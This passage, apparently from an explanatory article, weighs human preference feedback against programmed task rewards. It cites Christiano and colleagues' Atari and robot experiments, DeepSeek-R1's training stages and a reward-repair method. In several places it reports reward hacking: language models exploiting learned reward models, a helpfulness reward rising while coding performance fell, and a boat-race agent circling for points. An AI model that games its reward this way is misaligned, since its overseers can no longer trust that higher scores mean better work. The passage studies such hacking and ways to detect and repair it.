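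This reply works for the grid world, where everyone knows the aim. It is weaker for driving, where a complete measure would have to cover travel time, collisions, traffic law, fuel, wear, passenger comfort and effects on other people. Someone must also decide how to weight these, and passengers, pedestrians and regulators may disagree. The task reward for driving is therefore also a human judgement, made before anyone has seen the agent drive.

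### Preferences that beat the true reward

In some experiments, agents have earned more task reward by learning from human preferences than from the task reward itself. *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) hid the reward from the agent. A person watched pairs of one- to two-second clips of the agent's behavior and picked the better clip in each pair. A neural network learned a reward function from these choices, and the agent tried to maximize it.

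The clearest win for human feedback was in Enduro, an Atari driving game, where an agent trained on 5,500 human comparisons outperformed A3C trained on the game's score. Random exploration rarely gets past another car, so A3C seldom received points to learn from. People tended to favor any progress toward passing a car, so the agent trained on their feedback could start learning earlier. However, this was a single run, and its score was only comparable to that of DQN trained on the game's score.

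The agents also did slightly better than task-reward learners on simulated robot tasks, but there the 1,400 comparisons came from a program that picked the clip with more task reward. Christiano and colleagues suggest that the learned reward was better shaped because it gave credit to behavior that usually came before high reward. On one of these tasks, a four-legged robot called Ant, human preferences worked better than the program's. The people had been told to favor clips in which the robot stood upright, which proved more useful than a similar bonus in the original reward.

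These results show that a correct reward can be hard to learn from, which supports using human feedback as a means of earning that reward. They don't show that the task rewards were wrong, since Christiano and colleagues used those same rewards to score the agents.

Their other demonstrations come closer to showing that feedback can define the aim. A simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, made in under an hour. The researchers had no reward function for backflips. In Enduro, about 1,300 comparisons taught an agent to drive level with the other cars, although the goal of the game is to pass them. The researchers gave this feedback themselves and could judge the results only by watching.

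Learning from preferences has since become a standard part of language-model training. In games, researchers have continued to measure success by the score. *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari (2018)*, a follow-up that added human demonstrations, describes Atari scores as well-specified "true" rewards.

### Checked answers and preferences in language models

Most requests to a language model have no task reward, because no program can calculate how good a letter or a poem is, so developers often train a reward model on preferences between answers. But a program can check the answer to a math problem or run code on test cases. For these requests, developers have to choose between the task reward and the reward model, or combine them.

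*DeepSeek-R1 (2025)*, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, describes one way to combine human feedback with task reward. Its first model, R1-Zero, learned only from fixed rules that rewarded correct answers and the required format, and its accuracy on a 2024 mathematics competition rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. The researchers avoided learned reward models for these tasks because they had seen language models exploit them during long training.

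R1-Zero's reasoning was hard to read, however, and sometimes mixed English and Chinese. The reward rules measured correctness but not readability. For the next model, R1, the researchers added a reward for the share of words in the intended language. In a test on a smaller model, the added reward slightly reduced coding performance, but they kept it because people prefer readable answers.

The second stage of R1's reinforcement learning lasted 1,700 steps, and DeepSeek included general requests and preference rewards only in the last 400. DeepSeek found that using preference rewards for longer could lead to reward hacking, in which the model earns a high reward by exploiting flaws in the reward function. In one run, the helpfulness reward kept rising while performance on programming problems fell.

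This order is the reverse of TAMER+RL, where human feedback comes first and task reward later takes over. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training (2024)*, a survey since updated, explains that checked rewards first build fragile reasoning skills, and preference rewards become practical only once those skills are solid. In R1 the preferences are part of the goal, whereas feedback in TAMER+RL helps the agent reach a goal that the task reward defines. Stopping early limits the damage from errors in the reward model, much as annealing limits the damage from a mistaken trainer.

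The helpfulness preferences came from an earlier model, DeepSeek-V3, rather than directly from people. It compared pairs of answers, and the researchers kept 66,000 pairs with a clear winner. The final stage raised R1's score on ArenaHard, a test of open-ended answers, from 75.6 to 92.3, while its score on the mathematics competition rose only from 78.1% to 79.8%. But ArenaHard also uses a language model as the judge, and DeepSeek-V3 made its comparisons with a prompt in the same format. Some of the ArenaHard gain may therefore reflect what language models rate highly rather than what people find helpful.

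R1's results also provide little evidence about whether checked rewards or preference rewards should take priority when they disagree, which is the hardest part of the choice. Its training used checked rewards for reasoning questions and preference rewards for general ones, so the two rarely applied to the same answer.

### Telling which situation holds

Which signal should win depends on whether the task reward is complete, incomplete or wrong:

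| Task reward | Example | Suitable use of human feedback | Sign to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complete | Keeping a pole upright | Steering that fades, policy shaping or potential-based conversion | The reward ranks behaviors as informed people do |
| Incomplete | Driving with no term for passenger comfort | Feedback added permanently, or a fixed share of control | Two behaviors earn the same reward, but people clearly prefer one |
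| Wrong | Points for targets in a boat race | Repairing the reward, or learning from feedback alone | The worse behavior earns more |

An incomplete reward can become a wrong one as the agent improves. A driving reward without a term for comfort does little harm while the car is still learning to stay on the road. Once the car drives well, it can save time by accelerating and braking hard, which earns more reward but makes the ride less comfortable. If designers can name and measure what is missing, they should add it to the reward. Lasting human feedback is most useful for qualities they can recognize but not define.

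A wrong reward may still contain useful information. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking (2025)* keeps the written reward and uses human preferences to learn a correction that it adds to the reward for particular transitions. Correcting only a few transitions may be enough. In the boat race, removing the points for the three lagoon targets would make circling there worthless and leave the rest of the score unchanged. On a set of reward-hacking benchmarks, this method did better than learning a reward from scratch and needed far fewer preferences. The correction must be able to change the best policy, which potential-based conversion prevents.

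Before training, designers can write down pairs of behaviors that people would easily rank, such as crashing and staying parked, and calculate the total reward for each to see whether it gives the same ranking. If an agent later does something undesirable, they can compare the reward for that run with the reward for the same run without the undesirable part. These checks can reveal a bad reward, but they cannot prove that a reward is complete because they cover only behavior that someone has imagined or seen.

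When the trainer's feedback conflicts with the task reward, the conflict alone does not show which is wrong. In the example with two routes, the designer could show the trainer both routes from start to finish, with the number of steps in each. If the trainer then chooses the six-step route, the earlier feedback was a misjudgement and the task reward should overrule it. If the trainer still prefers the ten-step route, the designer should ask why before letting the feedback fade.

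As the trainer's influence declines, the designer can also regularly ask people to compare the agent's recent behavior with its earlier behavior, without telling them how much task reward the agent earned. If task reward rises while these people increasingly prefer the earlier behavior, the feedback was probably supplying something that the reward function lacks, and the designer should stop reducing the feedback's weight.
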